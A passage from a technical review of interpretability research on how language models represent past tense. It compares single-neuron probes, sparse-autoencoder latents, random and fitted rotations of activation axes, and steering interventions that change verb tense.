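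A single-neuron probe has only one weight and a threshold, so it can't memorise a list of words as a large probe can. But the neuron may respond to only a few very common words. If "was", "had" and "said" make up a large part of the past-tense data, a neuron that responds only to those three would score well. Counting each verb once when scoring the neuron would reveal this.

### A good ranking or a good probe

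A probe may do well on its ten top-ranked neurons because the ranking is good or because the probe itself is good. To separate these effects, Antverg and Belinkov trained linear and bell-curve probes on each other's rankings. They also tried class-mean rankings, random rankings and reversed rankings. Their experiments covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes including tense, and three layers of multilingual BERT.

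In almost half of these cases, top-ranked neurons gave better results than random ones, and random ones gave better results than bottom-ranked ones, with either probe. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. The bell-curve probe sometimes did better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons, and in other cases the reverse was true. For small sets, the linear probe was more accurate with neurons selected by the bell-curve method than with its own selection. Ranking neurons by the weights of a full probe is therefore a poor way to find the best one or two.

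They then tested whether the model uses the neurons that probing identified as informative. They shifted the selected neurons from their average for one tense towards their average for the other, and counted how often the model predicted the same verb in a different tense, such as "made" for "makes". In layer 2, shifting 30 neurons from the class-mean ranking changed the tense in 38% of predictions for English. Shifting 150 neurons from the bell-curve ranking changed it in only 26%, although that ranking was better for small probes.

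Antverg and Belinkov conclude that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. The conclusion is sound, but their comparison favours the class-mean ranking. They shift each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and the class-mean ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. A fairer test would give every set of neurons a shift of the same total length.

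### Sparse probes on the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues responded to this criticism by comparing several ways to select neurons, including exact search, and retraining the same type of probe on the neurons each method chose. They studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest model has 12,288 of these neurons and the largest has 524,288. They probed for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, morphology, natural and programming languages, two-word phrases and facts about people.

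The table shows F1 scores on held-out data, averaged over models and features. For each model and feature, the average includes only the best-scoring layer.

| How the neurons were chosen | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Seconds per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
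| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

A probe on one well-chosen neuron scores higher than a probe on eight random ones, and adding seven more well-chosen neurons raises the score by only 0.06 to 0.09. Choosing neurons by class-mean difference takes little compute and does as well as exact search at *k* = 1 and nearly as well at *k* = 8. The comparison favors this method, because every method started from the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest class-mean differences. Exact search considered only the top 50 of those and often ran out of time.

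These averages include some features, such as particular prefixes and suffixes, that sparse probes detected poorly but a probe on all the neurons detected fairly accurately. The suffix features are similar to the past-tense ending "-ed", and for them a learned direction across all the neurons worked better than a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model does not need dedicated suffix neurons because a token's spelling is already available from its embedding. The MLP activations still vary with the token, so a large probe can recover the suffix from many small differences.

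The study covers 22 morphological features, including past tense, but the grammatical neurons it describes in detail respond to verbs in general and to passives. In the largest model, one neuron is active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify nouns. Another responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passives or certain participles. Neither neuron matches a category from a grammar book, and a neuron that responds to past tense might not match one either.

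Model size had little effect on how many neurons a probe needed to detect parts of speech, but programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn common features like parts of speech, and that only larger models have separate neurons for rarer features. Larger size can also make a general feature harder to detect from one neuron. For example, a large model can replace a neuron for words in capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. Past tense could be split in the same way.

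**The choice of negative examples.** For tense, the probes had to distinguish past verbs from other verbs. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to all verbs could score well. Suppose 5% of tokens are past verbs, 10% are other verbs, and a fifth of the test examples are past verbs. A neuron that is active on every verb, regardless of tense, would have an F1 of 0.83 if the negative examples were random tokens, but 0.33 if they were other verbs.

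Restricting the test to verbs creates the opposite problem, because it ignores the neuron's activity on other tokens. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of past verbs, 5% of other verbs and 5% of all remaining tokens. Among verbs, 90% of its activations are on past forms. In ordinary text this falls to 50%, because most tokens aren't verbs. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and many of the others were on section headings.

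**Compound words.** The clearest evidence of superposition came from 21 two-word phrases such as "social security". The probes had to tell each phrase from others that shared only one of its words, such as "social media". Many individual neurons in the early layers did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many different unrelated phrases.

Adding the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" separated it almost completely from every other phrase observed. The sum works because each neuron also responds to a different set of unrelated phrases. If each responded to a random 1% of unrelated phrases, all three would respond to only one in a million. In early layers, single neurons also detected the phrases better than random combinations of neurons did, which suggests that individual neurons matter in those layers.

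Phrases are unusually well suited to superposition because each is rare and only one can end at any given token. Past tense meets neither condition, so finding that a model represents "social security" in superposition does not show that it represents tense the same way.

**Context neurons.** In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appeared to respond to a single kind of text, such as French, patents or code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but doing the same to a similar neuron in the largest model increased it by only 0.2%. The researchers found these neurons by averaging activations over whole passages. If past-tense narration is a context of this kind, a neuron that responds to it could score well on sentence tense while giving no information about individual verbs.

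Superposition is only one possible reason why a probe scores low with one neuron (*k* = 1) but high with a few. The feature may be a union of narrower features, such as "athlete" in a model with separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and other athletes. It may also be a combination of features, such as "living female footballer" in a model that needs its "living", "female" and "footballer" neurons together to identify one.

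For past tense, a union might consist of neurons for "said", for "was" and for regular verbs, and usually only one of them would be active at a time. In superposition, several neurons would be active at the same past verb, and each would also respond to unrelated text. Recording which neurons are active together can therefore distinguish a union from superposition. It is less useful for telling superposition from a combination, where several neurons are also active at once, so a researcher has to find out what each neuron responds to on its own.

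### One latent, one coordinate and the full probe

Researchers can apply the same method to the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this for a large collection of SAEs, mainly on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They chose the latents whose mean activation differed most between classes, trained probes on one, two or five of them, and focused on the results for one. The 35 tasks covered languages, programming languages, professions, product reviews and news topics, so none tested tense or any other grammatical feature.

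At layer 12, probes limited in the same way to the residual stream's own coordinates scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did significantly better. A plausible reason is that an SAE learns directions that fit the data, whereas the residual stream's coordinates are not a privileged basis. Having more candidates to choose from is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smallest SAEs had only about 4,000 latents, compared with 2,304 coordinates.

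Differences between types of SAE were small and noisy. The best single-latent scores came from SAEs with more than 200 latents active at once, which is more than researchers usually consider interpretable. A latent that detects a label well may therefore be hard for a person to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues also used probes to measure absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a narrower latent fires instead. They tested this on the first letter of words. They started with the best single latent and added another whenever it raised the F1 by more than 0.03, then measured how much of a full probe's direction was represented by other latents instead. Absorption was worse in larger dictionaries for nearly every type of SAE. The same procedure would suit verb endings, where the best "past" latent might miss "was" or "said".

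A latent can classify better than a coordinate and still do worse than a probe on the whole activation vector. Since an encoder computes its latents from that vector, they can't contain any information that the vector lacks. They could still help if they made the right direction easier to find from few or noisy examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and replicated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

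The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, and the ordinary probes could use all residual-stream coordinates at the last token. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With up to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also gave no average benefit with fewer examples, with unequal classes, or in a direct comparison with ordinary probes when some labels were wrong. These averages cover many kinds of text classification, so they don't show whether latents help with tense.

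Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored only that method on the test data, so that lucky choices wouldn't inflate the scores. Without this step, even the choice of layer can inflate a result. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 100 verbs. If their errors are independent, the best layer will appear to be about 88% accurate, or about 83% with 1,000 verbs. The Pythia averages above have some of this bias because they use the layer with the best held-out score, although the same bias raises the random baseline too.

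SAE probes also did worse than ordinary probes on most tests where the new examples differed from the training data. In one task, a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences was tested on examples in another language. One of its eight latents responded to mentions of living rooms, and another to materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the new examples by 0.024, and the same change raised the score on a question-answering task by 0.052. For tense, too, adding units can improve a probe on familiar text by picking up coincidences, such as a topic that was common among the past-tense examples.

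## Rotation studies: comparing the model's own axes with random and fitted ones

The neuron that best detects past tense in a layer may be no better than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. To test this, a researcher can replace the layer's axes with randomly oriented perpendicular axes, measure the same activations along them, and pick the axis that best detects past tense. If it does as well as the best neuron, the layer's neurons have no special relation to tense.

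### What a rotation changes

Changing the axes in this way is a rotation. It multiplies every activation vector *h* by a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so that QᵀQ = I. The distance between any two activations stays the same:

|Q*h*₁ − Q*h*₂|² = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)ᵀQᵀQ(*h*₁ − *h*₂) = |*h*₁ − *h*₂|²

Rotation doesn't affect what a probe on all the neurons can read either. Because (Q*w*)·(Q*h*) = *w*·*h*, the weights Q*w* give the same readings on the rotated activations as *w* gave on the original ones, and a penalty on squared weights is the same for both. The score of the best single axis can change, however. Since rotation preserves the arrangement of the activations, any change must come from the axes.

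Rotating the axes can raise the score as well as lower it. In the earlier two-neuron example, each neuron gives the correct tense 75% of the time. After almost any rotation, one of the two new axes gives it every time, because one of them is less than 45° from the tense direction. The neurons in that example are the worst possible axes for tense, but they would be the best if tense had its own neuron. If the tense direction is unrelated to the neurons, native and random axes should score about the same on average.

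Random rotations also provide a more realistic baseline than the 60% calculated earlier for the best of 768 neurons. That figure was based on equal, independent noise on every neuron, whereas rotated axes keep the layer's real noise. Rotation also leaves the number of axes unchanged, so lucky choices inflate the scores of the best neuron and the best rotated axis to a similar degree.

### The test on twelve language models

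De Varda and colleagues ran this test on the residual streams of four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one model each from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Pythia families. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text without attention, and the rest are transformers.

The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each text. They used 60% of the examples to choose the axis that correlated most strongly with a label, then measured that axis's correlation *r* on a held-out 20%. They kept both members of each minimal pair in the same split. They repeated this with ten random rotations and averaged the results over layers.

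The labels came from five sources. The Wug test contains invented words with a right or wrong inflection. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, and 12 of its tasks were used, with 1,000 pairs each. A third set tests category membership, such as whether caterpillars are insects or gems. The last two are people's ratings of 13,372 words, on six sensory dimensions and on three emotional ones. The table shows how far the native axes outscored random ones, and the score after a single rotation fitted to all the labels.

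| Label | Native minus random (*r*) | Models in which native is ahead | Fitted rotation (*r*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word inflection (Wug) | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Syntax (BLiMP) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

The native axes score slightly but consistently higher. When correlations are low, a gain of 0.038 corresponds to about one and a half percentage points of accuracy on two equally common classes, and a gain of 0.018 to less than one. De Varda and colleagues also rotated the axes in ten steps, and scores for every kind of label fell as the rotation increased.

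The lead varied among the layers included in the average. For word inflection, it was only 0.019 a quarter of the way through the models, which was not statistically significant, but 0.084 after the last layer, where all 12 models showed it. It therefore makes sense to include the last layer when looking for inflection neurons in the residual stream.

On BLiMP, the lead ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 across the 12 tasks and was significant in eight. It appeared larger when the error was in a word's form, as in agreement and irregular forms, than when it was only in the sentence's structure, as in which noun "himself" can refer to. The task on irregular forms is the closest to tense. It tests participles used as adjectives, as in "the hidden letter" and the ungrammatical "the hid letter", so an axis that distinguished participles from simple past forms would score well even if it did not distinguish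 past from present.

A few very noisy neurons could make the native axes score better than random ones even if no feature lined up with a neuron. If one neuron in a stream of 768 has 20 times the standard deviation of each of the others, its noise stays on one native axis, but a random rotation spreads it over all the axes. The noise variance of a typical axis then rises by about half, and its sensitivity falls by almost a fifth. De Varda and colleagues rescale every neuron to the same variance, which removes this advantage if they do it before the rotation, as their description suggests. They also leave out the first token of each text, and the last one if it is punctuation or a special token, because these tokens had far larger activations in most models and inflated the results.

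### What the fitted rotation adds

The native axes score much closer to the random ones than to the fitted ones. To fit a rotation, de Varda and colleagues write it as Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so they can adjust its entries by gradient descent without checking that the axes remain perpendicular. They start from the native axes, maximise the correlations on the training data, and keep the version that scores best on validation data. Fitted axes score higher than native ones in all 12 models for every kind of label.

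For a single yes-or-no label, fitting a rotation is almost the same as training a linear probe, because only one axis affects the score and the others need only be perpendicular to it. The gap between native and fitted axes therefore also measures the gap between the best neuron and a learned direction. If the readings follow bell curves, the fitted correlations of 0.679 for Wug and 0.782 for BLiMP correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 90%.

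Each label might need its own rotation, but the model has only one set of neurons, so De Varda and colleagues also fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks, counting each BLiMP task separately. Its scores were within 0.015 of those from separate rotations. The directions for these features can therefore be nearly perpendicular with little loss of accuracy. This does not show that a model could give every feature its own axis, because the 16 tasks need at most 23 axes, one for each yes-or-no label and each rating scale, and even the smallest models have 768. A model in superposition could pass this test as long as these particular features overlap little.

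The comparison also favours the fitted axes because gradient descent uses the labels to adjust them. For the native and random axes, the labels only help to pick one from a fixed list. Testing on held-out data prevents memorised examples from inflating the fitted rotation's score, but it doesn't remove this difference. Axes learned without labels, such as an SAE's directions, would be a fairer comparison for the neurons.

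The weights of full probes are more evidence that the axes are not arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues trained a full linear probe for each task and measured the excess kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few neurons have most of the weight. For a random direction, the weights follow a bell curve and the excess kurtosis is about 0. If one neuron in 768 had half of the squared weight and the rest were spread randomly, the excess kurtosis would be about 190. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than after random rotations, although some of the heavily weighted neurons may only be cancelling noise.

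### Why these results don't settle the question for tense

The Wug labels mark correct forms and the BLiMP labels mark correct sentences, so neither set identifies past tense. If the correct and incorrect inflections in a test were each half past and half present, a neuron that detected past tense perfectly would have a correlation of 0 with the label. The inflection results are therefore only suggestive about past tense.

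Averaging over tokens also weakens the signal from any neuron or direction that responds only at the verb. Suppose a neuron has a sensitivity of 3 at the verb, enough to identify the tense correctly 93% of the time. In a ten-token sentence where the other nine tokens add only noise of the same size, the average has a sensitivity of 3/√10, or 0.95, which is enough to identify the tense only 68% of the time. The native axes' small lead in these averages might therefore be larger or smaller at the verb itself.

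A rotation test for tense would be easy to run, because researchers already have labelled verbs and the activations of open models. They would read the activations at the verb, put all forms of a verb in the same data split, and compare the best neuron with the best axes from many random rotations. The multilingual BERT study by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues would be a good starting point. They found that two neurons largely separated English past from present, but two well-chosen random axes might do the same. If so, the result would show only that tense is easy to find along many directions.

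### Random directions among MLP neurons

Native axes should have a larger advantage in the MLP activations, which have a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B, using their 21 two-word phrases such as "social security". They multiplied the activations by a random matrix with normally distributed entries to get as many random mixtures as there were neurons. They took the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures with the largest difference between class means, trained a separate probe on each, and compared the 50 neurons and 50 mixtures with the highest F1 scores. They averaged the mixtures' results over five random matrices.

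The neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did. The researchers selected the best neurons and the best mixtures in the same way, so selection alone does not explain the difference. The random matrix is not quite a rotation, because its columns are not exactly perpendicular or equally long. This makes little difference when the test uses one column at a time, because each column still points in a random direction.

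Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes on larger sets and measured the loss, which still distinguishes between probes when their F1 scores are nearly perfect. The loss was generally lower with neurons than with mixtures. It fell steadily as the probes used more neurons, then leveled off. The researchers suggest that the point where it leveled off may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. They also think the experiment underestimates the neurons' importance, because the task was easy and the context of a phrase gives random mixtures other clues to detect.

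The phrases reveal little about tense, but Gurnee and colleagues include past tense in another comparison. They compare probes on *k* selected neurons with probes on *k* random directions, and report the results as averages over all the morphological features. They chose the neurons from thousands of candidates, while they took the first *k* random directions they drew, so any advantage for the neurons could come entirely from selection.

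### Perception and agreement between networks

Rotation tests began in computer vision. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated single neurons and random directions, and found recognisable themes in both cases. They concluded that individual neurons had no special status. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues counted the neurons that matched labelled visual concepts, rather than judging themes by eye. The count fell when they rotated the axes, even though rotation leaves the information in the layer unchanged. The results differ at least partly because the two groups tested different things. Many random directions can have a recognisable theme in their top images and still match labelled concepts less well than neurons do.

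Researchers can also run the test without labels. If a network's axes were arbitrary, we would not expect a second network trained from a different random start to develop neurons with similar responses. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduced a measure that pairs neurons across two networks and changes when either network is rotated, and found that image classifiers converge on similar neurons more than chance would predict. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense.

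De Varda and colleagues applied the method of Khosla and colleagues to language. Using 627 sentences as input, they matched every neuron in one model to its most similar neuron in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the native axes in all 12 pairs of models. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random initialization had a higher correlation, 0.30, which rotation reduced by a similar amount. The researchers also matched neurons to small regions of the brain's language network in people reading the same sentences. Rotation lowered that correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

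According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla and colleagues found in a 2026 journal article that native axes are much closer to the best possible rotation in sensory areas of the brain and in vision networks than they are in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language requires more reuse of the same neurons, because one activation vector has to carry morphology, syntax, meaning and the topic of the conversation. This is plausible, but differences in architecture could also explain the gap. The language results come from the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity acting on each neuron, whereas such a nonlinearity is standard in vision networks. Testing the MLP activations of the same language models would help separate the two explanations.

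There is a theoretical reason to expect agreement where such a nonlinearity exists. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks are close to the smallest possible for a sufficiently hard task, and they match up to a linear transformation in adjacent layers, then their individual neurons must match as well. The argument could apply to MLP neurons, but it doesn't predict special axes in the residual stream, so something else must explain the lead that de Varda and colleagues measured there.

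### Why the residual stream's axes are special at all

Some neurons in the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other, although in theory the stream has almost no preferred axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream neurons. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those neurons reached extreme values.

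The researchers again used kurtosis to measure the effect, this time on the activations themselves instead of a probe's weights. If every feature lies along a random direction, the entries of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis was far higher than 3 along the trained model's own axes, but almost exactly 3 when the same activations were measured along random axes.

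Replacing layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each block, with a version that works the same along any set of perpendicular axes did not remove the extreme values. This suggests that they don't arise because the standard version treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. Rounding error, which occurs because computers store numbers with limited precision, also seems an unlikely cause, since rotating the finished model's weights barely affected its loss.

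Elhage and colleagues then trained models with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared along the axes that the layers used for their computations, while the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3. When each read from and write to the residual stream had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. This suggested that the extreme values build up only when the layers share a set of axes, and it left the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, as the most likely cause.

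Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3). Plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 4 to 3, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only the first weight and so moves along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

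Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimiser. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which is also unaffected by rotation, even though that run took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the extreme values in that model.

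Extreme values are weaker evidence about grammar, because a neuron can have them without representing any linguistic feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that features learned by sparse autoencoders line up with the extreme neurons. De Varda and colleagues propose that tuning could reach the residual stream from MLP neurons. Adam also scales the weights that carry these neurons' outputs into the stream, so a residual neuron might receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and take on their tuning. Neither group has tested this. A good first check would be to run the rotation test with grammatical labels on both of Caples and Neuhaus's models. If Adam is responsible, the native axes should lose their lead in the model trained without it.

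The timing of the effect fits an explanation based on training. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters through 29 checkpoints and measured how much better the two models in each pair matched on their native axes than on random ones. The difference averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Because this measures agreement between models, it doesn't show when any grammatical feature moved towards the axes. Robinson (2025) likewise found that whether specialised neurons resembling those in the brain emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on the architecture.

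Researchers disagree about whether special axes help a language model. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating a feature on a few neurons could reduce interference, though they did not test this. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models are evidence against a large benefit in the residual stream. These models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, even the one in which every read and write used different axes. If concentrating features on particular residual neurons helped prediction much, that one should have done worse. A residual neuron's response to past tense may therefore be a side effect of the optimiser, even if the model depends on the tense direction to choose its verbs.

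## Intervention studies: changing tense through neurons or through directions

A probe can score well on tense even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can change a neuron or a direction while the model runs and see whether the verbs change, as Antverg and Belinkov did with neurons in multilingual BERT.

Researchers can also use interventions to compare neurons with directions, by measuring for both how often the change alters the tense and how much else it alters.

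### Two ways to swap part of an activation

An arbitrary change can push a model into a state that no text would produce. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by taking the new value from another input. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Yesterday she", and saves an activation, then runs it on a base prompt, such as "Every day she", replacing part of the activation with the corresponding part of the saved one. If "walked" is now more probable than "walks", the replaced part influences the choice of tense.

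Swapping the whole vector tests only whether a layer and token matter. To test a single direction *v* of length 1, the researcher replaces only the reading along it:

*h*new = *h*base + (*v*·*h*source − *v*·*h*base)*v*

Swapping the reading along one direction leaves the readings along all perpendicular directions unchanged. In the three-neuron toy model, "walks" had the activations (0.6, 0.3, −0.6) and a reading of 0.1, while "walked" had (0.9, −0.3, 1.2) and a reading of 1.3. Giving "walks" the reading of "walked" changes all three neurons, to (1.4, 0.7, 0.2). Swapping only the first neuron's activation gives (0.9, 0.3, −0.6) and raises the reading to just 0.3.

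Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, compared several methods for choosing what to swap. One of them, differential binary masking (DBM), selects neurons. It gives each neuron *i* an adjustable weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two activations:

new value of neuron *i* = (1 − sᵢ) × base value + sᵢ × source value

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the answer a successful swap should produce, and a penalty discourages swapping many neurons. A setting that tightens during training pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, so the method ends up swapping each neuron fully or not at all.

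Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new axes instead. It looks for *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix W, and swaps the readings along all of them:

*h*new = *h*base + WᵀW(*h*source − *h*base)

Training adjusts W towards the same goal, and both methods leave the language model's own weights fixed. A mask on *k* neurons is the special case of DAS in which each row of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so DAS can fit the training data at least as well as the mask. As with single neurons and directions, only better results on new data are therefore evidence for DAS.

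Both methods usually swap more than one neuron or direction at a time. Huang and colleagues swapped between about 1% and about half of the available dimensions, which is roughly 40 to 2,000 neurons in a residual stream of 4,096. They tried DAS with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions, and the larger numbers gave better scores for most properties. A mask that changes tense could therefore contain hundreds of neurons that have little effect individually.

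### A tense neuron in machine translation

The best-known success with single neurons comes from *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), in which Bau, Belinkov and colleagues trained LSTM networks on United Nations documents to translate English into five languages. An encoder represents each word of the English sentence with 500 neurons, and a decoder uses these to write the translation. The neurons in this study are outputs of the encoder's top layer, not MLP activations or part of a residual stream.

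For English-to-Spanish translation, the researchers found the encoder neuron that best predicted the tense of the corresponding Spanish word. At each English verb, they set this neuron's activation to a value computed from its average activation for each of the two tenses and an adjustable strength. They counted the change as successful if the Spanish word aligned with the verb had the desired tense. They tested number and gender the same way.

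| Change in the Spanish translation | Neurons changed | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Few of the failures kept only the original tense, which happened for 7% of the past verbs and 8% of the present ones. More often, the aligned Spanish words had neither tense (25% and 42%). Translation quality fell by about 2 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a translation in the present tense can't fully match a human translation in the past tense.

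Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to control because they are more distributed than tense. Spanish grammar may also explain part of the difference. Almost any verb can appear in either tense, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder has to choose a different noun to change the gender. In one example, it replaced the feminine "partes" with the masculine "partidos". If a noun has no synonym of the other gender, the intervention would fail however the encoder stored gender.

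The study's example translations also required extreme settings. To move "supported" into the present tense, the researchers set a neuron to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, a language that doesn't usually mark tense. The outputs of a standard LSTM lie between −1 and 1, so the decoder would never receive such values in normal use. The examples show that the neuron can influence tense, but an interchange intervention would better test whether its ordinary values do.

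A related neuron in an English–Arabic network was a fairly poor detector of tense, with an F1 of 0.56. Its activation had opposite signs for present and past verbs, and it recognised irregular forms such as "held", but it also responded weakly to plural nouns such as "videos", which end in "s" like "recalls". Its closest counterparts in the other translation networks were good predictors of tense. The best matches in networks trained only to copy English were much weaker, presumably because copying a verb doesn't require knowing its tense.

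### Steering the tense of whole sentences

In transformers, most attempts to change tense have used directions. Klerings and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the directions that they had computed from class averages for tense and aspect. Aspect distinguishes "she drove" from "she was driving". At every step of generation, they added a multiple of the target direction to the residual stream at one layer and at the latest token:

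*h*steered = *h* + α*v*

They then ran the finished text through the unmodified model and used their probes to classify its tense and aspect. A sentence counted as a success only if it had the target property, contained a verb and was not excessively repetitive.

With a prompt to write any sentence, steering produced the target tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. It produced the target aspect less often, in 66% and 51% of cases respectively. These figures come from the best combination of layer and steering strength for each model and property, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse.

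Steering also succeeded less often when the prompt called for a different tense or aspect. In one task, the model saw two examples of repeated sentences and had to repeat a third. In another, it had to convert a sentence to a different tense or aspect. The highest success rate on these tasks was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the lowest was 18%, for aspect in both models. These tasks are a stricter test than free generation because steering has to override the prompt.

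Steering damaged content more than fluency. Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability, and it rose only slightly in most settings. On a measure of similarity in meaning, steered and unsteered sentences scored 0.56 in free generation, 0.69 in the repetition task and 0.77 in the conversion task. Steering Llama towards the past replaced a sentence about the sun shining in the sky with one about a wedding day. Steering it towards the present produced a self-introduction by a 25-year-old in response to three different prompts.

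The timing of the intervention also mattered. In one example, the model was about to repeat "It is snowing". Steering towards the past just before the verb produced "It was snowing", while steering at the first token of the verb changed nothing. That lack of effect is consistent with how a model generates text, since the form of a verb is already set by the time the verb becomes an input. Steering at every step produced a sentence that began "It was a day".

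The steering strengths that worked ranged from 5 to 25 for Llama and from 100 to 250 for Qwen, which probably needed more because its activations are larger. Producing the same shift through one neuron would take a much larger change. The largest weight in a random direction in Llama's residual stream is about 0.06, so the neuron with that weight would have to change by about 17α to move the activation by α along the direction. This would also disturb every other feature that has weight on that neuron. Klerings and colleagues compared several ways of steering along directions, but did not compare them with steering through neurons.

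They also found that the directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular in Llama, with a cosine of 0.02. Two random directions in that space would typically be about as close to perpendicular, so tense and aspect seem to be stored independently.

### Steering with latents in several languages

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) examined tense in Llama 3.1 8B in eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They extracted simple clauses from annotated texts and automatically created past, present and future versions of each. Linear probes could read the tense at the main verb from the early layers onwards.

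To find where the model uses this information, the researchers gave it a complete sentence followed by the same sentence cut off before the verb. They added noise to the embeddings that carried tense, then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct verb recovered. Restoring attention outputs produced a clear peak in recovery near layer 16 across the languages. Restoring MLP activations had a smaller effect, which appeared near layer 15.

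This test doesn't isolate tense, because the missing verb appears in the first sentence and the model can copy it. Restoring an activation near layer 16 might restore the verb's identity as well as its tense. Comparing "ate" with "eats" as possible continuations would separate the two.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues then steered the model with SAE latents at layers 15 and 16. They chose English latents that were related to words such as "did" and "will" and had large weights in a tense probe. They tuned this selection on 30 questions per tense, then tested the model on 500 multiple-choice questions per tense, in which it had to choose the correct one of three verb forms after a cue such as "Yesterday". They multiplied the latents for the correct tense by 2 or 5 at one or both layers.

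| Correct tense | English, original model | English, best strengthening | German, original model | German, best strengthening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past | 81% | 84% | 63% | 68% |
| Present | 39% | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| Future | 76% | 85% | 44% | 45% |

The gain for the English past is only 3 points, or 15 questions, and it comes from the best of six settings. Reducing the latents to a tenth of their normal activation lowered English accuracy by at most 2 points, so the model can do the task almost as well without much of what they contribute. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that other features compensate, because tense is partly distributed and redundant.

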